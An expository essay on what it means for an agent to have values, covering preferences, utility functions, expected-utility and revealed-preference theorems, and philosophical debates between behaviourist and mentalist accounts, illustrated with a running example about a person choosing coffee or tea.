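# What It Means for an Agent to Have Values: Revealed Preference, Utility, and Terminal and Instrumental Values

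## Preferences, utility functions and the question of what values are

In the everyday sense, to value something is to consider it good, important or worth having. People say that a friend values honesty or comfort, and they readily say similar things about a dog, a firm or a chess program. Such statements help explain what an agent does and predict what it will do next. An agent here is whatever does the choosing, whether or not it has a mind. Economists and philosophers have built exact theories around these statements but disagree about what makes the statements true.

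Suppose Ana drinks coffee most mornings. She likes the taste and needs to be awake by nine, but she wishes she wanted coffee less. Someone who only watched her kitchen would think she values coffee, since she rarely reaches for the tea on the same shelf. Someone who could look into her mind would find a desire for coffee, even on mornings when the beans have run out and she drinks tea. On reflection, Ana herself might say that coffee has too much of a hold on her and that she would rather be someone who could easily go without it. If asked what the coffee is for, she would say it is partly to be alert at work, which a better night's sleep would also achieve. Her choices, desires, reflections and purposes all bear on what she values, but they support different conclusions.

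Much of the argument about cases like Ana's uses the vocabulary of economics and of decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choice. That vocabulary starts from comparisons between options.

### Preferences

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option against another, as when Ana ranks coffee above tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations". They are subjective because they always belong to some agent, either a person or a group, which excludes "Coffee is better than tea" when it is meant as a truth for everyone. They are comparative, which excludes "Coffee is good", and they are evaluations, which excludes factual comparisons such as "Coffee contains more caffeine than tea".

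How one describes the options matters. In the same entry's example, whether a person prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter, so the goods alone do not determine her ranking. Likewise, Ana's coffee at eight in the morning and her coffee at midnight are different options, and a careful description includes whatever makes a difference to her.

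The basic relation is "at least as good as, for this agent", which theorists write A ≿ B. Two others follow from it. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not. She is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both hold. Most of the theory then rests on two conditions:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.

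Completeness rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. A gap differs from indifference because an indifferent agent has compared two options and ranked them equally, while an agent with a gap has no ranking of them. Ana may have a gap because she has never compared two roasts, though a minute's thought would show her which she prefers. Or that thought could go either way, because she has no settled preference yet. Or the options may be too different for her to compare, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

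Transitivity excludes cycles, such as preferring coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee. It also requires indifference to carry over: someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. Suppose Ana, who takes her coffee black, is offered a thousand cups. The first has no sugar, and each cup after it has one more grain than the one before, so the last has 999. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. If her indifference were transitive, she would be indifferent between those two as well. An ordinary person's tastes can therefore violate transitivity without anything seeming wrong with them. Whether a rational agent would have to change such tastes is a separate dispute.

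### Numbers for a ranking

When preferences are complete and transitive and the options are finite in number, one can write the options out in a list from best to worst, with ties where the agent is indifferent. A utility function puts numbers on that list. It gives every option a number so that

u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if A ≿ B.

For finitely many options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. If they are, we can build one by giving each option the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If Ana ranks coffee above tea and tea above hot water, coffee gets 3, tea 2 and hot water 1. No assignment of numbers can match incomplete or intransitive preferences, because "greater than or equal to" is complete and transitive on the real numbers.

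The numbers 1000, 2 and −7 represent Ana's ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, and so does any other set that keeps the order. Theorists call such a function ordinal because it represents only the order of her preferences. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers have no meaning, so we can't conclude from 3, 2 and 1 that tea lies halfway between water and coffee for Ana, or from 1000, 2 and −7 that she finds tea and water much alike.

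Averages of ordinal utilities show nothing about which gamble an agent prefers, because they can change while the agent's preferences among the options stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two fair coin flips, one between options with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, the other between options with utilities 0 and 5. The first flip averages 3 and the second 2.5, so the first looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order, so the new numbers represent the same preferences, but the second flip now averages 5 and looks better.

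With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that a utility function exists. Suppose someone ranks drinks by the amount of coffee in them and uses the amount of milk only to break ties. If both amounts can vary continuously, her ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it. Each amount of coffee would need its own interval of numbers to represent different amounts of milk. These intervals could not overlap, but the number line cannot hold that many separate intervals. Gérard Debreu published a counterexample of this kind in 1954. Theorists usually exclude such cases by also requiring, roughly, that sufficiently small changes to the options do not reverse a preference.

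The word "utility" suggests more than a position on a list, and it once meant more. According to the encyclopedia article *Utility*, the word began as a synonym for usefulness, and in 1750 Ferdinando Galiani defined it as a thing's capacity to bring us happiness. Later economists largely assumed that people pursue pleasure, and they explained preference in terms of utility. On their view, Ana would prefer coffee because it gave her more pleasure. In the first decade of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure and argued that social scientists should make do with comparisons. His objection made preference the basic notion and the utility function a summary of it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference itself in terms of choice. In the modern sense, then, a utility of 3 for coffee does not measure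 how much Ana enjoys it.

### Lotteries and expected utility

An ordinal function doesn't show whether Ana finds tea nearly as good as coffee or barely better than hot water. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, addressed this by introducing chance. A lottery, in their sense, is an option that yields one of several prizes with stated probabilities.

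Let A be coffee, B tea and C hot water, and fix the ends of a scale by setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The machine in Ana's office is unreliable: it gives coffee with probability p and otherwise only hot water. She can also have tea for certain. If the machine never failed she would use it, and if it always failed she would take the tea, so somewhere in between there should be a probability at which she does not mind which she gets. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance of coffee is 70%. Then

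u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

On a scale where hot water is 0 and coffee is 1, tea is at 0.7. If she had been indifferent between tea and a 5% chance of coffee, with hot water otherwise, tea would be at 0.05, barely better than hot water compared with coffee.

The middle part of that equation is the lottery's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If Ana ranks lotteries by expected utility, her utility of 0.7 for tea determines many choices she has not yet faced. A machine that works 60% of the time has expected utility 0.6, so she will take the tea. A kettle that produces tea half the time and plain hot water the other half has expected utility 0.35, so she will choose a machine with a 40% chance of coffee over it.

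These numbers contain more information than a ranking, so fewer changes preserve all of it. The table below shows how Ana's scale changes under two transformations that keep the three drinks in the same order.

| Scale | Coffee | Tea | Hot water | Average for 70% coffee, 30% hot water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10u + 20 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 27 |
| u cubed | 1 | 0.343 | 0 | 0.7 |

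Ana is indifferent between the lottery and tea, so the two should score the same. They do on the first two scales, but on the third, the lottery scores about twice as high. Cubing the numbers would be harmless if they only had to rank the options. Because they must also give the right averages, the only changes allowed are multiplying them all by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each.

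### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far, the example has assumed that Ana ranks lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this ranking from conditions on preference alone. In *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, Moscati describes their theory as a "preference-based version" of an older one. Leonard Savage extended it a decade later, and it became the dominant economic model of individual decisions.

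Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Write pL + (1−p)N for the compound lottery that yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise, and treat a compound lottery as the same option as the simple lottery with the same overall chances. The theorem has four axioms, which apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

1. Completeness: L ≿ M or M ≿ L.
2. Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
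3. Continuity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then for some probability p, pL + (1−p)N ∼ M.
4. Independence: for every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)N.

Continuity guarantees that the balancing point in Ana's story exists. It implies that the agent would risk any outcome, however terrible, for even a modest gain if the chance of that outcome were small enough. Many people object when the terrible outcome is death and the gain is ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, at some tiny risk of a fatal accident.

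Independence is the main axiom behind the result that an agent ranks gambles by their average utility. Suppose Ana prefers tea to juice and must choose between two coin flips. Both give her cake on heads, but on tails the first gives her tea and the second gives her juice. Since the flips differ only on tails, she should prefer the first, however much she likes or dislikes cake.

Now for the result. Write L(o) for the probability that lottery L gives to outcome o. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries L and M,

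L ≿ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ L(o) × u(o), summed over all the outcomes.

Another function v represents the same preferences in this way exactly when v = au + b for some positive number a and some number b.

The proof follows the steps of Ana's example. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. (If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, they can all get the same arbitrary utility.) For every outcome in between, Continuity guarantees that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility, as 0.7 did for tea. Independence then lets us replace each prize in any lottery with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. This produces a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the overall chance of the best equals the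 original lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that a larger chance of the best outcome is better, so the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The uniqueness clause makes utility like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, but comparisons between intervals don't depend on them. If tea lies seven tenths of the way from water to coffee, that remains true under every permitted change of scale. A utility of 1 for coffee means nothing by itself, even if another person's coffee also has utility 1 on her own scale. Theorists disagree about what the size of the intervals shows about how good the options are.

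Real choices seldom come with stated probabilities. Nobody tells Ana how often the machine fails, for example. Savage's 1954 theorem covers such cases. Its options are acts, whose outcomes depend on which state the world is in (machine working, machine broken), and it has more axioms. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy them, a probability function over the states and a utility function over the outcomes together represent the agent as maximising expected utility. The theorem derives the probabilities from preferences between bets. If Ana would rather bet on the machine working than on it being broken, for the same prize, that suggests she thinks it is more likely to work. On the usual reading, the probability function represents her beliefs and the utility function represents her desires.

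The encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* treats maximising expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of an agent's way of deciding. Ana meets this standard if she acts as if she were maximising expected utility, even if she doesn't follow it as a procedure or have the concept. The theorems establish that suitable numbers exist when an agent's preferences meet certain conditions. They don't establish whether anything in Ana's head has the magnitude 0.7.

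### Three questions about values

Three questions about values are easy to confuse: what it is to have a value, what counts as evidence that an agent has it, and what structure values have (for example, whether they are complete or transitive).

The theorems belong to the third question. In a survey of utility theory, Fishburn observes that most utility theories, stripped of everything non-mathematical, are abstract theories of relations between pairs of things. The simple result about rankings holds for any complete and transitive relation on a finite set, including "at least as tall as". Because the proof is the same whether ≿ stands for choices, feelings, judgements or heights, it cannot show which of them a preference is.

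Researchers also disagree about the second question. Fishburn reports that some behavioural scientists accept only choices as evidence of what people prefer and give no weight to what people say they prefer, but he does not adopt this restriction himself. Accepting it would still leave the first question open. An economist can use what Ana takes from the shelf as evidence of her preference without thinking that her preference consists in taking it, just as a doctor can use a thermometer to detect an infection without thinking that the reading is the infection.

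The three questions affect one another. Completeness is the clearest case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the axiom can be nearly trivial or quite demanding, depending on what one takes preferences to be. If a preference is just a pattern in choice, Ana satisfies completeness almost automatically, because she has to do something at the shelf, and walking away empty-handed counts as one of the options. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another, she may pick a cup without having made any such judgement, and the gap in her preferences remains.

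There is no settled view on whether utility functions correspond to actual mental entities. Moscati (2023) lists this question among the issues that have accompanied expected utility theory through its history, and reports that there is no consensus on many of them. The answer also affects which things can have values, since anyone who thinks that values require a mind will hesitate to attribute them to firms and simple machines, however orderly their behaviour.

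There are four main answers to the question of what preferences and values are. Revealed preference theorists hold that preferences are just patterns in choice, so "Ana prefers coffee to tea" summarizes what she chooses or would choose. Mentalists hold that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices. Dietrich and List (2012) defend this view for economics in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, comparing such states to electrons, which scientists count as real even though they cannot observe them directly. Interpretationists hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of it assigns, so Ana wants coffee if the account that makes most sense of her includes that desire. The fourth answer is that valuing is a kind of commitment that goes beyond wanting, so Ana could want coffee every morning without valuing it.

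## Values as patterns of choice

According to revealed preference theorists, someone who had watched Ana's kitchen for years and could say what she would take from the shelf in any situation would know everything about her preferences. This view grew out of the economics of shopping, where researchers often have little data besides prices and quantities.

### Samuelson's attempt to do without utility

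By the mid-1930s, most economists who studied demand treated utility as only a ranking of preferences. But they still made assumptions about that ranking which nobody could observe, such as an increasing rate of marginal substitution: the more tea and the less coffee Ana has, the more extra tea it takes to make up for losing another cup of coffee. In 1938, Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this, except that it led to plausible predictions about what people buy. He complained that even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from purchases and derive the theory of demand from a condition on their consistency.

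Economists now call his condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. It concerns baskets of goods that someone buys at different prices. Write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. If a shopper buys x at prices p and a different basket y at prices q, the axiom requires that

if p·x ≥ p·y, then q·y < q·x.

The first inequality means that she could have afforded y when she bought x, so economists call x "directly revealed preferred" to y. The second means that, if her budget was the amount she spent, she could not have afforded x when she bought y.

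Suppose that one week coffee costs 2 a cup and tea costs 1, and Ana buys four coffees and two teas, or (4, 2). The next week coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2, and she buys (2, 4). Each basket has these costs:

| Prices of coffee and tea | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 10 |

Ana spent 10 each week, when the other basket would have cost 8. Her purchases therefore reveal a preference for (4, 2) over (2, 4) and for (2, 4) over (4, 2), which violates the weak axiom. If she had bought the same baskets in the opposite weeks, she would have spent 8 each week when the other basket cost 10, and there would be no violation. But then her purchases would not reveal which basket she prefers, because she would never have picked one when she could afford the other.

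A violation does not show that anything is wrong with Ana. She may have stopped liking coffee between the two weeks, or bought the second basket for a visitor. The test assumes that her tastes stayed the same and that her ranking of two baskets does not depend on what else is on offer. The second assumption does not hold for everyone.

### From purchases back to utility

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle. Suppose Ana buys one drink a day for three days:

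- On Monday coffee costs 2, tea 1 and juice 3. She buys coffee, though she could have afforded tea.
- On Tuesday coffee costs 3, tea 2 and juice 1. She buys tea, though she could have afforded juice.
- On Wednesday coffee costs 1, tea 3 and juice 2. She buys juice, though she could have afforded coffee.

Each day the remaining drink was too expensive, so no two of these purchases violate the weak axiom. Together, however, they reveal a preference for coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee.

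In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom that excludes cycles of any length. Ordinal utility theory makes a prediction about demand that the weak axiom does not imply. Suppose the price of coffee rises slightly and we compensate Ana for her lost purchasing power. The change in how much tea she buys should equal the change in how much coffee she would buy if the price of tea had risen by the same amount instead, again with compensation. Houthakker showed that his axiom implies this prediction, so ordinal utility and revealed preference had the same consequences for demand. Samuelson had written in 1938 that he could not see why the missing prediction was important. By 1950 he said he had always wanted a theory with the full empirical content of ordinal utility, on firmer observational foundations.

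Samuelson's apparent change of mind may not have been a real one. *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019) argues that the usual picture of the young Samuelson as a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility is misleading. On Moscati's reading of his work as a doctoral student at Harvard, Samuelson supported an ordinal-utility approach from about the middle of 1938.

Sydney Afriat took the last step in 1967, when he showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. The condition he needed is slightly weaker than Houthakker's, since it allows for indifference between baskets. Economists now call it the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Number the purchases, so that the shopper buys basket xᵢ at prices pᵢ. Basket xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ if a chain of purchases leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, and at each step she could have afforded the next basket when she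 bought the one before it. The axiom requires that

if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ.

In other words, she never buys a basket when a basket revealed preferred to it costs less. Ana's original pair of baskets violates this, because she paid 10 for (2, 4) when (4, 2) cost 8. Her three days of drinks also violate it, because she paid 2 for juice on Wednesday when coffee cost 1.

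According to Afriat's theorem, the following conditions are equivalent for any finite list of purchases at positive prices:

1. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
2. There are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each for every purchase, such that Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) for all i and j.
3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every xᵢ is at least as good as any other basket the shopper could have afforded at the time.

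A function is concave if, as we keep adding the same things to a basket, each addition raises utility by no more than the one before. The word "increasing" matters because a function that gave all baskets the same utility would fit any purchases.

The numbers in the second condition provide a recipe. Uᵢ is the utility of basket xᵢ, and λᵢ is roughly the utility of a little more money when she bought it. The utility of any basket x is then the smallest of the values Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ). We can try this on the pair of purchases that passed the test, where Ana buys (2, 4) when coffee costs 2 and (4, 2) when tea costs 2. Setting both U's to 8 and both λ's to 1 gives, for a cups of coffee and b cups of tea,

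u(a, b) = the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b.

When coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, every basket Ana can buy for 8 has 2a + b ≤ 8, so none has a utility above 8. The basket she bought has a utility of exactly 8. The same reasoning works for the other week.

The function a × b, the number of coffees multiplied by the number of teas, fits these purchases equally well. But if Ana had 8 to spend, and coffee cost 4 and tea cost 1, she would buy eight teas and no coffee under the function from Afriat's recipe, and one coffee and four teas under a × b. Another function that fits, the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b + 1, gives (4, 2) a higher value than (2, 4), while the other two give them equal values.

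Consistent purchases narrow down the possible utility functions without identifying a single one. Economists who want to predict new choices usually start with a family of functions, estimate which member best fits the observed choices, and use it to calculate their predictions. Those predictions depend partly on the family they started with.

### A method, a rule of evidence and a claim about preferences

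"Revealed preference" can refer to this method of fitting utility functions to choices. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls economics an "inference culture" because so much of its empirical work tries to recover things like preferences from data, and his chapter on AI alignment also covers revealed preference tests. The phrase can also refer to the rule that economists should use only choices as evidence, or to the claim that preferences are just patterns in choice, which is the only one of the three that is an account of what it is to have a preference.

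The method does not depend on the claim, because choices can be evidence of a preference that consists in something else. The rule of evidence does not follow from the claim either. Even if Ana's preference for coffee consists in what she would choose, a questionnaire or a brain scan might still be good evidence of what she would choose.

The rule that only choices count as evidence may also misdescribe what economists do. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of other evidence, and that it must, because the theory has content that no general procedure for eliciting choices could reveal.

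Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, calls the name "revealed preference" a misnomer. The name suggests that choices are evidence of an underlying psychological state, but the theory's main defenders do not use "preference" to refer to any psychological state.

### The case for leaving psychology out

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the theory in "The Case for Mindless Economics", an essay written in 2005 and published in 2008. They argued against the enthusiasm for behavioural economics and for neuroeconomics, which uses brain measurements to study economic decisions. A 2006 post on the economics website Econlib uses an analogy to illustrate what it presents as the best part of their argument. A study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, because the two are about different things. Similarly, if an economic model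 is only about what people choose, a discovery about what happens in their brains cannot by itself contradict it.

Gul and Pesendorfer accept that psychological insights can inspire economic models, as the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out. But the argument about cats and prime numbers only works if economic models are just about choices, and Econlib complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making this true by definition.

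Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, gives a more careful argument for reading the models this way. He lists seven doctrines that often go together and says that Gul and Pesendorfer accept almost all of them. He rejects several, including the doctrines that only choices and their external circumstances are evidence for economic models and that we can observe choices without relying on any psychological theory. He defends the "shorthand story", which holds that a model that assigns preferences to someone concisely describes what that person would choose.

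Clarke compares this to a physicist's model of a ball rolling down a frictionless plane. A physicist who uses the model believes only that friction is small enough to ignore. An economist can likewise use a model in which Eve prefers lobster to steak without believing anything about Eve's mind. The economist believes only that Eve has a preference in a technical sense. On Clarke's definition, Eve weakly prefers x to y if, in at least one circumstance, she would choose to receive x for certain when y was also on the menu. Suppose Eve would always choose lobster when it was available, and would always choose steak over salad when it was not. She then strictly prefers lobster to steak and steak to salad in the technical sense.

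This reading is meant to protect economics from misguided criticism. Suppose a psychologist found that Eve never consults any ranking when she orders. This would refute the claim that a ranking in her mind guides her choices, but not a claim about what she orders. Evidence that she would order something else would still count against the model, even if it came from a psychology laboratory.

Clarke's definition covers hypothetical choices as well as actual ones, as does the most defensible form of the theory. If only actual choices counted, Ana could not have a preference between two drinks she had never had to choose between. Counting hypothetical choices also means the competing utility functions can be right or wrong about what she would choose. Whether Ana would buy any coffee at a price of 4 is a fact about her, even if coffee never costs that much.

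But nobody can observe a choice that Ana never makes, so including hypothetical choices gives up part of the theory's appeal. We also need to limit which hypothetical situations count, since Ana's tastes have presumably changed completely in some of them. Clarke counts only situations in which the agent's preferences, in the ordinary psychological sense, are the same as they actually are. He acknowledges that this prevents his definition from reducing preferences to something non-psychological. His argument therefore supports a view about what economic models mean, but leaves open what it is for Ana, outside any model, to prefer or value coffee.

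The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives further reasons for keeping psychology out of the models. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that the theory's core motivations survive the standard criticisms. The advantages she sees come from treating the agent as a black box. Economists can keep their subject separate from psychology and neuroscience, they need not rely on psychological theories they have reason to doubt, and they can apply the same model to agents that make decisions in very different ways. (She has also argued that ordinary desires are too coarse to be the preferences of decision theory.)

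The philosopher Lukas Beck replied in 2024 that we can have these advantages without equating preferences with choices. According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, much as a mousetrap is whatever catches mice. A functionalist can say that Ana has a preference while knowing almost nothing about the mechanism behind it. If Beck is right, economists can treat preferences as states that cause choices without saying how people decide.

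### Choices that rest on false beliefs

Suppose Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado. If her preferences were simply her choices, she would prefer eating the wasabi to leaving it, and we might expect her to take another spoonful. The philosophers of economics Daniel Hausman and Alexander Rosenberg have raised this objection. Hausman, quoted by Clarke, argues that economists can infer preferences from choices only if they make assumptions about what the agent believes. Models of shopping usually avoid the problem by assuming that people know what they are buying.

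Thoma responds by describing options in terms of the agent's beliefs. In her view, the description must be consistent with what the agent believes about her options, as long as those beliefs don't contradict each other. It must also include any feature the agent perceives that affects her choices, meaning that in some situations she would choose differently if she believed the feature was absent. Sam's option was therefore to eat something she took to be avocado, so we can't infer from her choice whether she likes wasabi. On this view, which Thoma calls a "limited mentalism", the description of the options depends on what the agent believes, but a preference is still just a pattern in her choices between them.

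A drawback of this reply is that we can no longer tell what someone has chosen by watching. Imagine two friends who go to the same pizzeria, one because it is his favourite and the other because he wrongly believes that his own favourite is closed. Hausman points out that, on Thoma's account, they have made different choices. We could find this out by asking them, but then we would be using evidence other than choices. We could also try to infer their beliefs from their behaviour, but we would need to assume something about their preferences. If a man walks past a pizzeria, this suggests that he thinks it is closed only if we already believe he would like to eat there.

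Beck objects to the requirement that the description include every feature that affects choice. He asks why these features matter and others do not. In Sam's case, the obvious answer is that she cares whether the paste is avocado but not about, say, the colour of the spoon. Beck concludes that Thoma's account relies on information about what motivates the agent, under another name. Other philosophers have proposed describing options by the features that the agent's preferences respond to, and Beck argues that their approach and Thoma's would pick out exactly the same features.

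A revealed preference theorist can accept Beck's explanation and still leave it out of her theory. Thoma's requirement concerns only whether Sam would choose differently if she believed something else, which is a fact about hypothetical choices. Beck shows that the theorist needs the same facts as her opponents, but not that she has to describe them as facts about motivation. The wasabi case is a stronger objection to the older project of discovering preferences from behaviour alone.

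### Whether a pattern can explain a choice

We often explain people's choices by their preferences. If someone asks why Ana took the coffee, we might answer that she prefers it to tea. But if her preference is nothing more than her choosing coffee over tea, our answer seems to mean that she took the coffee because she took the coffee. Nothing can cause itself, so critics conclude that revealed preferences cannot explain choices.

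Some defenders of the theory accept this. Vredenburgh quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who holds that we assign an option more utility because someone chooses it. He calls the reverse claim, that she chooses it because it has more utility, the "Causal Utility Fallacy". On his view, the theory can predict people's choices, but it doesn't explain why they make them.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, rejects the view of explanation that the objection relies on. On a unificationist account, we explain things by showing that many different facts fit a few general patterns. Ana's choice of coffee this morning would then be one instance of a pattern that also covers what she buys when prices change and which gambles she accepts. The explanation isn't circular, because the pattern includes much more than this morning's choice. Whether fitting a choice into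 a pattern is enough depends on what we want from an explanation. A railway timetable also covers thousands of departures compactly, but it doesn't explain why any of the trains leave when they do.

In her later paper, Vredenburgh argues that revealed preferences can also provide causal explanations. She treats a preference as a disposition, a standing tendency to choose in certain ways in certain circumstances. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. A dog with a threshold of 0.4 stays where it is if at least 40% of its neighbours are dogs, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell where that is true. Cats follow the same kind of rule. When the groups are about the same size and share a threshold, the resulting pattern is random if the threshold is below one third and segregated if it is above.

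Changing the threshold changes the outcome, and on the account of causation that Vredenburgh assumes, this makes the threshold a cause. The reasons behind the threshold don't affect the outcome. One dog might dislike cats, while another might enjoy a mixed neighbourhood as long as dogs make up 40% of it. She argues that the disposition then explains the outcome better than the psychology does, because it captures what these agents have in common. Similarly, a firm in a competitive market may have to act as if it wanted to maximise profit in order to survive, whatever its managers want.

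Schelling's model leaves out house prices, incomes and institutions, so it mainly shows that explanations of this kind are possible. It also explains a pattern across a whole population. Vredenburgh accepts that a psychological explanation is often better for a single person's choice, partly because a person's reasons can also help explain what she does when she meets new options. Vredenburgh's defence is therefore less helpful for explaining why Ana took the coffee.

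Beck criticises the attempt to give revealed preferences a causal role. He uses an interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X, while leaving Y's other causes alone, would change Y. Suppose that Ana prefers coffee to tea and, as the Independence axiom requires, also prefers a coin flip for coffee to a coin flip for tea. If we changed only her first choice, perhaps by pushing her hand towards the tea, we would still expect her to choose the coin flip for coffee, because whatever in her produces her choices would not have changed. To change both choices, we would have to change that underlying cause. Beck argues that when economists make causal claims about preferences, they have in mind this cause rather than the choices it produces.

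A revealed preference theorist could instead say that circumstances cause choices, and that a preference is a pattern connecting the two. Beck accepts that this is sometimes possible, but he thinks the circumstances will have to include psychological states such as expectations. He discusses an example from Francesco Guala in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give, and he is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did.

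The theorist can describe this difference in terms of hypothetical choices, since only Tony would give if he expected others to. But Tony's regret is evidence of the difference even before anyone has seen him and Vince behave differently, and Beck argues that the theorist has no straightforward explanation of why. She could point to how people with such regrets have behaved in the past. Her opponents can also say that the preference that would lead Tony to contribute makes him regret that the fair won't take place.

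Vredenburgh's dispositions may seem to avoid these problems, because a standing tendency differs from any particular choice. But if changing the tendency means changing whatever produces it, her view is hard to distinguish from functionalism. She replies that functionalism attributes mental states to things that don't seem to have minds, and that some dispositions depend as much on the surroundings as on the agent. She borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant whose path across a beach is complicated mainly because the beach's surface is. Ana's kitchen is much simpler. The coffee and the tea are on the same shelf, so if she keeps reaching for the coffee, most of the explanation has to be something about her.

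## Values as states of mind that cause choice

Mentalists think Ana's preference is a real state of her mind that causes her to take the coffee. Such a state can combine with a belief to produce a choice, so their view avoids the objections about false beliefs and causation. But mentalists have to explain what kind of state a preference is.

### A ranking that includes everything

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, starts from the way economists use preferences. Besides completeness and transitivity, he identifies three assumptions that economists usually leave unstated. The first is that an agent's ranking of two options does not depend on the context or on what else is on offer. The second is that the ranking stays largely the same over the period the economist is studying. The third is that the ranking determines what the agent does, so she never knowingly takes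 one option when she prefers another that is available. Real people's preferences often violate these assumptions, but a preference must at least be the kind of thing that could satisfy them. Hausman concludes that preferences are total subjective comparative evaluations.

An evaluation, in his sense, is any ranking that influences choice, whether it comes from long thought or a passing mood. It is comparative because it ranks options against each other. It is subjective because it ranks them as the agent understands them, so Sam, who mistook the wasabi for avocado, ranked it as avocado. It is total because it includes everything that affects the agent's choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. A ranking of drinks by taste alone would be partial, while Ana's total ranking also reflects the price, the jitters and any promise she has made to cut down.

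Hausman's use of "prefer" differs from the everyday one. Someone might say she would prefer to stay in bed but has promised to help a friend move. If she gets up and helps, then in his sense she prefers helping.

Such a ranking can cover things the agent never gets to choose. When Ana votes, she chooses which box to mark, but her preference about who wins explains her vote. Hausman argues that her past votes help predict how she will vote between two new candidates only if they are evidence of what she thinks of the new candidates' policies and personalities. In game theory, too, a player's best move often depends on how she ranks outcomes that only her opponent can choose between.

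A complete ranking of this kind would be extremely hard to produce. Whether someone prefers two scoops of ice cream to one may depend on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) rejects Hausman's definition and argues that economists don't need an explicit one, although he thinks Hausman has produced a useful model of the theory. He rejects the definition partly because he thinks cognitive science has refuted the idea that people weigh every consideration in this way. He also points out that the economists who shaped the field after the war deliberately treated preferences as a starting point and refused to explain them.

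Hausman admits that some of his earlier wording suggested that people do all this weighing, but he replies that he never meant that, since nobody could do it. Attributing a complete ranking to someone is an idealisation, but it works well enough when she is choosing from a short list of cars. He accepts Angner's history but thinks that economists such as Samuelson misdescribed their own practice.

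This reply makes the account easier to believe but less informative. If any ranking that influences choice is an evaluation, whatever its source, then we learn very little about Ana's mind from the fact that her preference is an evaluation.

### Sen's objection to a single ranking

Economists often use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argued that one ranking cannot represent all of these. He thought a person who had no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool", even if her choices were perfectly consistent.

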